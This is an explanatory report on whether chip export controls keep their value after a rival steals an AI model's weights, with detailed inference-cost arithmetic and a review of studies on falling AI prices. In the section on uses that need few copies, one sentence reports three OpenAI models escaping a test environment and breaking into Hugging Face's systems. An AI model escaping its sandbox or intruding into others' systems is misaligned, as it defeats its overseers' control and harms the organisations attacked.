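# Cheaper AI Inference and the Case for Chip Export Controls After Model Theft

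## Why would chips matter to someone who already has the model?

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that companies use to build and run artificial intelligence. The best-known reason is that a rival without good chips will struggle to train a leading AI model of its own. Another is that the rival might get a leading model anyway, most simply by stealing it from an American company. It would still need large numbers of chips to run the model for large numbers of people, so limits on chips should still work after the theft. The strength of this argument depends on how many chips a model needs, and engineers have become good at reducing that number.

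### Copying a model and running it

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, called weights. A computer combines these with a piece of text to work out what text should follow. During training, the developer sets the weights by feeding the model enormous amounts of text and adjusting them a little at a time, which uses thousands of chips for weeks or months. After training, anyone who has the weights can run the model, a process called inference or serving. The model reads and writes in tokens, fragments of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and it writes its answers one token at a time.

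The hard part of stealing a model is getting past the developer's security. After that, copying the weights takes little time or storage. For example, DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published for anyone to download, has 671 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, which fits on a one-terabyte drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer them in about nine minutes. A model ten times the size would take an hour and a half.

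Running the model costs far more than copying it, because the chips must calculate with 37 billion of DeepSeek-V3's weights for every token they produce for every user. In this report, a "running copy" means one continuous stream of output at 20 tokens a second, or roughly 900 words a minute. One set of weights loaded onto a group of chips can produce many such streams at once. A million people using the model at the same moment need 20 million tokens every second, and supplying them takes more chips or more tokens from each chip, not more copies of the file.

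Someone who steals a model's weights gets none of the chips that its developer already has. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that training a frontier model takes a vast number of chips, which can then be used to run it. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has put the number of simultaneous copies in the "millions".

### The argument

Laid out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

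1. A rival with far fewer good chips than the developer may steal a frontier model's weights.
2. The stolen model is useful to the rival in proportion to the number of copies the rival can run.
3. Running copies takes chips.
4. Export controls limit the rival's chips, and so limit the copies.
5. Therefore export controls keep their value after the theft.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *DeepSeek's success isn't much of an update on a smaller US-China gap*, came closest to stating the whole argument. Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, was answering people who saw DeepSeek's releases as a sign that China was catching up. He thought the releases changed little, since he already expected China to steal the leading American models if powerful AI arrived soon. (He expected the United States to do the same if a Chinese company led and kept its models closed.) With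 roughly equal models, the two sides could still differ in how much computing power they have, how long they take to adapt what they stole, and how well they use their AI. Greenblatt ranked computing power first because the AI systems themselves can speed up work on the other two. He concluded that export controls matter a great deal, but that they must cover the hardware that runs models and not only block large training runs.

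Greenblatt thought the likelihood of theft depended on how capable the model was. He expected a system that could speed up AI research labour tenfold to be poorly secured and easy for any interested state to steal. He expected somewhat stronger security for a system better than top human experts, but thought it would probably be stolen too. He expected security to be good enough to prevent the theft of a system far beyond human ability. So in his version, the first premise holds for the early powerful models but not for the later ones. These are one informed person's guesses, and he presented them as guesses.

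Lennart Heim reached much the same conclusion about rivals that train their own models. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that Chinese developers would match American models that year, and argued that this would matter less than people feared. He compared chips to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make a flagship product, but it cannot make many of them, and it pays more for each. Heim also compared AI systems to "virtual employees". An economy with roughly ten times the computing power can field proportionally more of them, in drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research itself. From the second premise on, the argument is the same whether the rival stole its model or trained it, so Heim's reasoning also applies to a thief.

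Heim gives no evidence that ten times as many AI employees do ten times as much good. The factor of ten is also rough. His own chart gives the United States 77 per cent of computing power and China 12 per cent, a ratio of a little over six.

The third statement comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Why America Wins* imagines China stealing finished weights and the secret methods behind them, yet still trailing by three to six months through 2028 because it has about a fifth of America's chips. Most of the argument concerns research rather than serving users, and for research the group looks at how much computing power a single project can gather. It imagines China pooling 10 per cent of the world's supply in one national project while the leading American company holds 15 to 20 per cent. The American project would then have at most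 twice the computing power of the Chinese one, a much smaller advantage than the fivefold one between the countries.

The group's estimates also cast doubt on the second premise. The group modelled a case in which AI enlarges the pool of research talent a thousandfold, with every AI worker as productive as the best human researchers, and found that progress became only 25 times faster. The researchers had plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. If the same relation held at every scale (a crude assumption), ten times as many AI researchers would speed up the work about threefold. In research, then, usefulness grows much more slowly than the number of copies. Chips still constrain the rival, but partly because it needs them for experiments as well as for running copies.

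The third premise is the least controversial. The Asia Society has reported that Zhipu, a Chinese developer with a capable model of its own, had to cap sign-ups for its coding product when demand overwhelmed its servers.

### How real is the theft?

Policymakers in Washington take the possibility of model theft seriously. In April 2026, senators asked Amazon how many Chinese nationals on its staff had direct or indirect privileged access to model weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argued in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that the government should treat security at the leading developers as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to the companies.

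Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, warned five American companies that Chinese theft of an advanced model's weights could wipe out the US lead with a click, as Reuters reported in Alper's *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. If chips limit what a thief can do with a model, Khanna overstated the danger, because the theft would close the gap in models but not in hardware.

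However, Alper noted that few cases of stolen weights have come to light, and no one is publicly known to have run a stolen frontier model at scale. American companies have given detailed accounts of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another using its answers. Anthropic alleges that operators it linked to Alibaba had more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation produces an imitation without taking the original weights, but the imitation's owner needs chips to run it, just as a thief would need them to run a stolen model.

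It is also unclear whether China would steal a model to serve it to millions of people. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026), who studies AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that China's motives are mixed. Lohn saw a growing reason to steal because the best models now give hackers an advantage. Anthropic had also withheld its Mythos model from general release, so a state that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it. But China blocks American AI services within the country, and Lohn described Chinese companies as competing for users with free models that are good enough for many jobs.

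That strategy exposes a gap in the fourth premise. Anyone who downloads a published model runs it on their own chips, and Lohn noted that even major American companies run Chinese models on their own servers. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* argued that more chips outside the United States currently favour Chinese models, because most of the strongest freely available models are Chinese. A holder of stolen weights could therefore publish them to spread the model well beyond what its own hardware could support, but everyone, including its rivals, would have it too. For published models in general, Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) argued that developers lose control once a model is published, and that export controls still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

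### If each copy needs fewer chips

Ord's report shows how much the argument depends on the cost of running a model. Ord considered a future in which models improve mainly by doing more computing on each task. If each task takes a hundred times as much computing, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Stealing the weights then becomes much less appealing, because the thief avoids the cost of training but still pays the full cost of running the model, which is now larger. Ord was cautious about the overall effect, writing that the change "somewhat" lowers the importance of securing weights. An earlier version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), did not include that qualification.

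The same arithmetic works in reverse, and there lies the main objection to the argument. The number of copies a holder of the weights can run is

N = C / c

where C is the holder's stock of chips and c is the number of chips each copy needs. Export controls act on C. Engineers act on c. If c falls tenfold, 100,000 chips do what a million did before, and the fourth premise loses force: the controls still limit chips, but a limit on chips no longer means much of a limit on copies. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) raised a broader form of this worry, claiming that "algorithmic adaptation", weak enforcement and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. It proposed adding further controls, on large training runs and on who may send queries to a model. Neither would hinder someone who has stolen the finished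 weights and runs them on private machines.

The objection can mean either that the holder will soon have enough chips for its purposes or that the gap between the holder and the original developer will close. A hypothetical example shows how much these claims differ. The holder has 100,000 H100-equivalents and the developer's side has 1,000,000, where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. Each H100-equivalent can run 100 copies of the model at once. All three figures are chosen for illustration.

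| | Holder's copies | Developer's side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 million | 100 million | 10 to 1 |
| After both need a fifth of the chips per copy | 50 million | 500 million | 10 to 1 |

If more efficient inference lets a government run the 50 million copies it wants for its own officials and companies, up from 10 million, the controls no longer keep it from meeting that goal. But if the developer adopts the same savings, the ratio between the number of copies each can run stays the same. To show that the gap closes, a critic needs a further reason, such as savings that only the government can make or a point beyond which extra copies add little.

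Whether the number of copies matters in absolute terms or relative to a rival's depends on what the holder wants the model for. A task of fixed size, such as translating a ministry's paperwork, needs a certain number of copies, however many the other side runs. Greenblatt, Heim and the AI Futures Project were all writing about rivalry, where each side's total matters relative to the other's, so pointing out that China could soon run plenty of copies does not answer their argument.

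### Uses that need only a few copies

Some uses of a stolen model don't require a large national supply of chips. Ord made an exception for a thief who wants high performance on a small number of tasks, such as getting information for acquiring chemical or biological weapons. A Just Security article on export controls for model outputs observed that an adversary with the weights can also strip out restrictions or study the model to develop a competing one.

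Cyberattacks offer the clearest recent evidence, although they didn't involve stolen weights. Lohn described a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, in a series of attacks on real victims. The attacker used ordinary techniques but gained an advantage from the number of approaches the AI could try. In July 2026, three OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. People familiar with the matter said the attack took hours and that a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*.

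A small operation needs little hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so nine can just hold DeepSeek-V3's weights at one byte each, and sixteen leave spare memory for running it. The holder in the example above has 6,250 times that many chips. Export controls could hardly keep sixteen chips from a determined state, so the developer's own security is the main defence against theft for these purposes.

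## What decides how much work a stock of chips can do?

The number of chips each copy needs follows from throughput, the tokens a chip produces per second for all its users together:

running copies = chips × throughput ÷ tokens per second per copy

A chip that produces 2,000 tokens a second can run 100 copies of a model at 20 tokens a second each, the rate assumed in the earlier example of the two fleets. A chip's throughput depends partly on how fast it calculates and partly on how fast it fetches numbers from its memory, and a model can reach the limit of either one while the other has capacity to spare.

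### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model is a stack of layers (DeepSeek-V3 has 61), and a pass is one run through all of them. At the end of a pass, the model gives a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks a token.

In each layer, a step called attention lets the model use the earlier text. For every token, the model computes a "key", which it compares with later tokens to determine whether the earlier token is relevant, and a "value", which holds the information to pass on if it is. A token's keys and values don't change once computed, so the chips store them in a "KV cache". Without the cache, the model would have to process the entire text again for each new token.

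The work falls into two phases, which *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022) named and analysed separately. During prefill, the chips read the prompt and fill the cache. All of the prompt's tokens are available at the start, so the chips can process them side by side, and a 1,000-token prompt can take a single pass. During decode, the model writes the answer. Each new token depends on the one before, so the model normally writes one token per pass, and a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 passes.

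The chip fetches the weights from its main memory again for each of those passes. An H100 has only about 50 megabytes of fast storage near its calculating circuits, which is too little to hold the weights between passes.

### What one token costs

For each token, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, which makes about 74 billion operations per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives 250 billion for the same model, but that figure is for training, which also involves working backwards through the layers to adjust the weights.

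Memory takes more bookkeeping. Chips usually process many users' requests together, in a batch, and one read of the weights serves them all. But each request has its own cache, which the chips must read separately:

bytes read per decoding pass = parameters read × bytes per parameter + batch × tokens of text so far × cache bytes per token

A dense model uses every parameter for every token, so the chips have to read them all. A mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3 uses only a few of its sub-networks for each token, but different tokens use different ones, so the chips still have to read nearly all of them for a large batch.

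For a standard model, the size of the cache follows from the design:

cache bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

For each token, the chips store a key and a value for every head in every layer. Heads are the separate comparisons that attention makes in parallel. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates the memory this takes for Llama 2 13B, an older model from Meta. The model has 40 layers with 40 heads each, and every key or value is 128 numbers stored in two bytes apiece, so each token adds about 819,000 bytes. A single conversation of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 gigabytes, a quarter as much as the model's weights.

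Newer models need a much smaller cache. At two bytes per number, Zhao and colleagues put it at 516 kilobytes per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 328 for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 70 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 needs less because it stores a compressed summary of 576 numbers per layer instead of separate keys and values for every head. A 10,000-token conversation therefore takes 0.7 gigabytes with DeepSeek-V3 and 5.2 with Llama 3.1 405B.

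### Why it is cheaper to serve many people at once

NVIDIA lists the H100 at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, with memory that delivers 3.35 trillion bytes a second. According to a footnote in NVIDIA's datasheet, the first figure assumes "sparsity", a hardware shortcut for models in which many weights are zero. (This is unrelated to mixtures of experts, which engineers also call sparse.) In ordinary use, without the shortcut, the H100 performs half as many operations, about 1,979 trillion a second.

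Suppose one H100 runs Qwen-2.5 72B, a dense model, with each parameter stored in one byte. Reading the 72 gigabytes of weights takes 21.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.07 milliseconds. With a single user, the chip therefore spends more than 99 per cent of its time waiting for memory, which engineers call being memory-bound. Adding users takes almost no extra time at first, because the chip can read the weights once and use them for everyone's tokens. Once the arithmetic takes as long as the reading, the chip becomes compute-bound, and each further user slows everyone down.

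Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, derives the batch size at which this happens. Write P for the number of parameters, p for the bytes per parameter, b for the batch, F for the chip's operations per second and M for the bytes its memory delivers per second. Then

time to read the weights = pP / M

time to do the arithmetic = 2Pb / F

and the two are equal when

b = pF / 2M = (1 × 1,979 trillion) / (2 × 3.35 trillion) ≈ 295

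For Qwen-2.5 72B, ignoring the cache for the moment, the arithmetic works out as follows:

| Batch | Reading weights | Arithmetic | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5 ms | 0.07 ms | 47 | 47 |
| 32 | 21.5 ms | 2.3 ms | 1,490 | 47 |
| 295 | 21.5 ms | 21.5 ms | 13,700 | 47 |
| 590 | 21.5 ms | 42.9 ms | 13,700 | 23 |

Increasing the number of users from one to 295 multiplies the chip's output by 295 without slowing anyone down. Doubling the number again to 590 adds no output, so each user's speed falls by half.

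The number of parameters drops out of the formula, so the same batch size suits a dense model of any size. The batch size also barely changes under more realistic assumptions. Erdil assumes that chips sustain only about 70 per cent of their advertised arithmetic speed and 75 per cent of their memory speed, which moves it to 276. How To Scale Your Model calculates a batch size of 240 for 16-bit numbers on one of Google's chips, the TPU v5e. It checks this with timings of a small model, in which the time per pass hardly rose until the batch size reached about 240, then grew in proportion to it.

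Newer chips produce more tokens but need a similar batch size to do it efficiently, because their arithmetic and memory speeds have risen together. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip start-up MatX, put the ratio of the two speeds at around 300 on most graphics chips in a lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Reiner Pope* (2026). He said the ratio had stayed fairly stable over three generations of NVIDIA hardware, from the A100 to the B100. A mixture-of-experts model needs a larger batch than a dense model, because each token uses only a fraction of the weights that the chips read.

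Large-scale serving is affordable because batching lets many users share each read of the model's weights. Pope estimated that running a model without batching can make each token a thousand times more expensive. That may not matter to a user who wants only one copy. Zhao and colleagues report that a server costing about $10,000, with a consumer graphics chip, can run the full DeepSeek-V3 at nearly 20 tokens a second. This setup needs no export-controlled data-centre chip, but buying enough servers to run a million copies this way would cost $10 billion.

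Prefill rarely has this problem, since a single prompt of a few hundred tokens is enough to keep the chip busy. On the hardware of its day, *SARATHI* (2023) found that a token written in decode took 200 times as much processing time as a token read in prefill when the chip handled one request at a time, and 16.7 times as much when it handled 18. But *SPAD* (2025) found that memory speed matters more in prefill when prompts are very short, around 64 tokens, because the chip does too little work each time it reads the weights. Memory speed also matters more for very long prompts, because of attention.

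### Why large batches stop helping

The derivation above counts only the weights. With more users in a batch, each read of the weights serves more of them, but each user also adds a cache to read. Once caches account for most of the reading, a bigger batch helps little.

In an example from How To Scale Your Model, Llama 2 13B runs on eight TPUs with conversations of 8,192 tokens each. Raising the batch 15-fold, from 16 conversations to 240, increases the theoretical maximum output only from 788 to 964 tokens a second. If the cache were a fifth of the size, the maximum at a batch of 240 would be 4,529 tokens a second. The full-size cache also fills the memory of all eight chips at a batch of about 16, while the smaller one allows a batch of 64.

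This explains why *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found decode still memory-bound at batch sizes from 100 to 2,000. At the larger sizes, the caches accounted for much of the reading. Models that reason at length before answering make the problem worse because they spend a larger share of their time in decode and build up longer caches.

The users' caches must also fit in memory. On the single H100 running Qwen-2.5 72B, the weights leave 8 of the 80 gigabytes free. At 328 kilobytes per token, 295 users would each have room for 83 tokens, roughly one short paragraph. One chip therefore cannot achieve the efficient row of the table, and a real service would spread the model over several chips to free up memory.

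DeepSeek-V3's compressed cache reduces how much data must be read from memory, but using the compressed form takes about four times as much arithmetic in the attention step. Erdil concludes that models with this design tend to become compute-bound on long texts, while most other models become memory-bound.

### The ceiling for DeepSeek-V3

If an H100 did nothing but arithmetic for DeepSeek-V3, at full speed and without waiting for anything, it would produce

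1,979 trillion ÷ 74 billion ≈ 27,000 tokens a second

or about 1,340 running copies. The weights are too big for one H100, so this is really each chip's share of the output from a group. Real services run far below it, including DeepSeek's own.

The simple formula omits some arithmetic, which explains part of the gap. The chips must calculate for every token of the prompt as well as every token of the answer, so a service that reads as many tokens as it writes can write at most half as many as the simple formula gives. (It can avoid some of this work by keeping the cache for recurring text, such as standard instructions or the earlier part of a chat.) Attention adds about 16 million operations for each earlier token in the text, according to Erdil's formula applied to DeepSeek-V3's 61 layers and 128 attention heads. At 4,600 earlier tokens, attention takes as much arithmetic as everything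 else combined, which halves the ceiling again.

Memory limits how much work chips can do. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes, which leaves 609 for caches, or about 870 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. Generating the next token in every conversation requires reading everything in memory, which takes 24 milliseconds. Each conversation therefore advances at 42 tokens a second, and the sixteen chips together produce around 36,000 tokens a second. That is about 2,300 per chip, less than a tenth of the ceiling, even if nothing else slows the chips down. This output equals that of 113 standard copies per chip, although each chip's share of memory holds only 54 conversations at a time, because each conversation advances at about twice the speed of a standard copy.

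Making each pass take longer wouldn't help, since the memory is already full. Pope told Dwarkesh that passes commonly take about 20 milliseconds because a chip needs roughly that long to read its entire memory once, and there is no point in reading it twice. Operators instead try to make the most of the memory they have. *FengHuang* (2025) describes serving software that keeps the share of memory taken by weights as small as possible and gives most of the rest to caches. *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (2026) explains that requests also reserve some of that space while the chips are still processing their prompts, which leaves less for users who are already receiving answers.

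**Communication between chips.** DeepSeek-V3's experts are spread across different chips, and nine experts process each token in every layer. Zhao and colleagues calculate the traffic from a token representation of about 7,000 numbers, sent at one byte per number and returned at two. This makes 189,000 bytes per layer, or 11.5 megabytes per token over all 61 layers. A network link of 50 gigabytes a second per chip could handle about 4,300 tokens a second, a sixth of the arithmetic ceiling. A bigger batch doesn't help, because each token adds the same amount of traffic. This limit is rough, and DeepSeek also designed the model so that each token's experts sit on at most four servers, within which chips can exchange data without using the network.

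The network also limits how fast any one user can receive an answer. Zhao and colleagues calculate a best case of 67 tokens a second on this kind of network, if each chip handles 32 tokens at a time. With the much faster connections in NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 linked chips, the same calculation gives about 1,200, though they had not tested this. A common type of exchange among the chips in an H100 server takes at least 30 microseconds, even to combine a single byte, according to Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a plainer account of Erdil's work. A 100-layer model that needed four such exchanges per layer would spend at least 12 milliseconds of every pass on them.

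This matters for export controls because a government can limit how fast chips communicate as well as how fast they calculate. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made to comply with export rules. Its direct links to other chips run at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 900 for the H100. DeepSeek compensated with eight network cards per server and the four-server rule. The restriction made more work for its engineers but didn't stop them from building a large-scale service.

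The faster users expect answers, the less work each chip can do. Smaller batches give faster answers because each pass has less to do, but they leave more of the chips' capacity unused. Erdil modelled how a company would serve DeepSeek-V3 to customers who value speed highly, with a small drafting model to help. The best arrangement used 54 H100s to serve 247 requests at 116 tokens a second each, or about 530 tokens a second per chip, which is 2 per cent of the ceiling. Customers do pay for speed. Patel noted that some coding tools offer answers 2.5 times as fast for six times the price.

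People waiting at a keyboard want quick replies, but a government using stolen weights to run software agents overnight may not care how long each one takes. It could use larger batches, which slow each agent but let the same chips run more of them. This helps only up to a point. Pope pointed out that an ultra-slow service would save little, because each request still needs its own arithmetic and its own reads of the cache.

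### What engineers can change

Engineers can reduce five quantities in the formulas, each by its own method:

| Quantity | What it affects | Method that reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per number | Memory for weights and caches, and bytes read per pass; also the speed of arithmetic if the chip supports the smaller format | Quantization: storing or computing the numbers with fewer bits |
| Active parameters | Arithmetic per token, at two operations each | Mixture of experts: using only a few of the model's sub-networks for each token |
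| Passes per token | How often the chips read the weights for a given length of answer | Speculative decoding: a cheap drafter proposes several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass |
| Cache size | How many conversations fit in memory, and how much the chips read for each | Attention retrofits: changing a finished model so that it stores or reads less about earlier tokens |
| Model size | Memory for weights, bytes read per pass and, in a dense model, arithmetic per token | Distillation: training a smaller model to imitate the large one |

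## How fast is the price of a fixed capability falling, and why?

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Prices can fall for reasons that don't help someone running a stolen model on a fixed stock of chips, so the number of chips needed for each copy may not fall as fast. If it did, after a year 100,000 chips could run as many copies as 1.3 million could at the start. The holder in the earlier example could then run more copies than the developer's side could at the start, which is why limits on chips can look pointless.

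### How researchers measure the decline

Researchers hold capability constant by picking a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, and finding the cheapest model that could reach it at each date. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for six benchmarks, using the prices companies charge per million tokens. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In December 2024, Microsoft's much smaller Phi 4 cost 12 cents and scored 53 per cent. The price of GPT-4's score had fallen about 310-fold in 21 months. Epoch's fitted trend, which also includes the models in between, shows a 40-fold decline per year.

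Epoch estimates that the price of a fixed capability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The 900-fold figure matches the data for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond. The price of reaching that score fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to 12 cents that December. This is roughly a 60-fold fall in seven months, based on only four models, and it becomes 900-fold only if the fitted trend continues for a full year. The slowest declines, at about 9-fold a year, are for matching the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they cover about a year and a half. Epoch warned that the fastest declines were recent and might not persist.

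According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Roodman and his co-author Luke Emberson found that the price of a capability falls by about 66 per cent a quarter when it is new, but by only 32 per cent a quarter after two years. Over a year, the first rate would cut the price about 75-fold and the second less than 5-fold. The slowdown was pronounced in three of their five benchmarks. They suggest that the first company to offer a capability can charge a premium, which disappears as competitors catch up and engineers reduce costs. If so, part of the steep early decline comes from shrinking profit margins, and the cost of running the model falls more slowly than its price.

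A price per token can also mislead, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT (2026) therefore priced whole benchmark runs, multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the lowest price any provider charged. They took prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tracks them. They had 138 prices covering 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices covering 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix bugs in real software. Their third benchmark was a set of competition mathematics problems.

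They then fitted this equation to each benchmark:

log(cost of a run) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

The logit is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. It spreads out scores near 0 and 100 per cent, where small changes can represent large differences in ability. At a fixed score, β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, so the cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year.

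Gundlach and colleagues excluded a model from their main sample if an earlier one had both a better score and a lower cost. Among the remaining models, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on the mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified. They summarise this as 5-fold to 10-fold. The uncertainty range for SWE-bench Verified runs from a 32-fold fall to a rise, so costs there may not have fallen at all.

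When Gundlach and colleagues included every model, the declines shrank to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and 7-fold on mathematics. Their main sample includes a later model only if it is cheaper or better than earlier ones, which makes the trend steeper. They reply that people who care about cost would choose among the best-value models anyway, and that developers may have designed the others for speed or different skills. The level of performance made a larger difference than the choice of sample. Costs fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores on GPQA Diamond, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

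Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, looked at the whole market for text and code models and not only at its cheapest offers. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, combined thousands of benchmark scores into a single capability estimate for each model, then fitted prices to it:

log(price per token) = α + β × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how the price of a given capability changes over time. Between January 2025 and July 2026, that price fell by about 40 per cent a year, a factor of only 1.7, with a 95 per cent interval from 10 to 59 per cent. Zhu also tracked the listed prices of individual models, which fell by just 7 per cent a year. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly. The whole decline came from new models that offered more capability at about the same price. Half of the decline occurred in two months of 2025, when models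 such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

| Study | What it prices | Period | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | Late 2021 to early 2025 | 9-fold to 900-fold |
| Roodman | The cheapest way to reach a given score | 2023 to 2026 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score, best-value models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5-fold to 10-fold |
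| Zhu | Tokens at a given capability, all models | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold |
| Zhu | Tokens from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold |

These figures disagree partly because they measure different things. A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model saves far more than one who pays the market's average price. The estimates also depend on which models are included and how they are weighted. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 7-fold a year, or about 22-fold when the most-used models were given more weight. Zhu's broader estimate weights every listing equally and uses published prices, which leave out private discounts.

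The trend in the price of a completed task is less clear. Zhu withdrew an earlier result on this after concluding that the data didn't establish it. Artificial Analysis had measured how many tokens each model used per task only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to all the earlier months. Three versions of the calculation disagree on whether the price rose or fell. They also can't test Roodman's estimate, because they cover only 14 of the 87 models behind it. Roodman and the MIT group therefore have the better evidence on cost per answer, though only for benchmark questions. Roodman's five benchmarks cover mathematics, hard science and games of skill, a narrow sample of what a government or company would want done.

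*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that an o3 model that OpenAI released in January 2025 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score at a small fraction of the cost. But customers who stayed with an existing model mostly saw no price cut. Of the 203 models that Zhu could price in both July and August 2026, 72 per cent kept exactly the same price.

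### Margins, chips and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues divide the decline into three causes that multiply together: competition, better hardware and what they call algorithmic progress. They start with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. If prices fall faster for closed models than for open ones, the difference probably reflects shrinking profit margins. They then adjust for chips, using an estimate that the hardware cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, and attribute the rest of the decline to algorithms.

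Their results for best-value models work out as follows:

| | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly fall in cost | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Better hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |

The competition row compares all models with open ones, which makes it a rough version of the researchers' comparison between closed and open models.

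The two benchmarks give similar estimates of algorithmic progress, but both estimates are uncertain. The 90 per cent intervals are 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and 1.4-fold to 7.9-fold on mathematics. The result also depends on using only the best-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model on GPQA Diamond and adjusted for hardware, the cost of a given score rose slightly, though a modest fall was within the margin of uncertainty.

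Open-model prices may not track costs very closely either. In discussing an earlier version of this work, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues agreed with a commenter that many hosts set prices for services designed to reply quickly. Faster replies leave more of a chip's capacity unused, so these prices can overstate what the same tokens would cost someone willing to wait.

The best available score has become more expensive even as a fixed score has become cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned at greater length. This trend is based on only seven record-holding models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks. Both trends can hold at once. For example, if the cost of inference falls 10-fold but a slightly better score takes 100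 times as much inference, the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one.

A thief who wants the best model pays this higher cost. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, progress on GPQA Diamond among best-value models slowed by about half. Researchers disagree about how long the extra cost lasts, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that harder tasks often need more steps.

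### Which savings work on a stolen model?

A holder of stolen weights benefits only from changes that let its own chips run more copies. In the formula N = C / c, these changes reduce c, the number of chips per copy.

Lower profit margins don't reduce the compute needed to run a stolen model. The holder runs the model on its own hardware and pays no provider a margin, so if OpenAI halves its prices by cutting its margin, the holder's chips produce as many tokens as before.

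Export controls are supposed to keep better chips from the holder. The holder may still smuggle some in or buy improved chips from domestic manufacturers, but these increase C. C is measured in H100-equivalents, so a chip with twice an H100's computing power already counts as two. Also treating the improvement as a reduction in the compute needed per copy would count it twice.

New models account for most of the headline price decline, but they don't make an old model cheaper to run. If a government had stolen GPT-4 in 2023, Phi 4 would not have let it run more copies of GPT-4. Once Microsoft published Phi 4's weights, the government could have switched to it and beaten GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond with far less hardware, but so could anyone else. Good published models help a country that is short of chips, which is a challenge to chip controls in general. But they also make an old stolen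 model less valuable, since a free one can do some of the same work.

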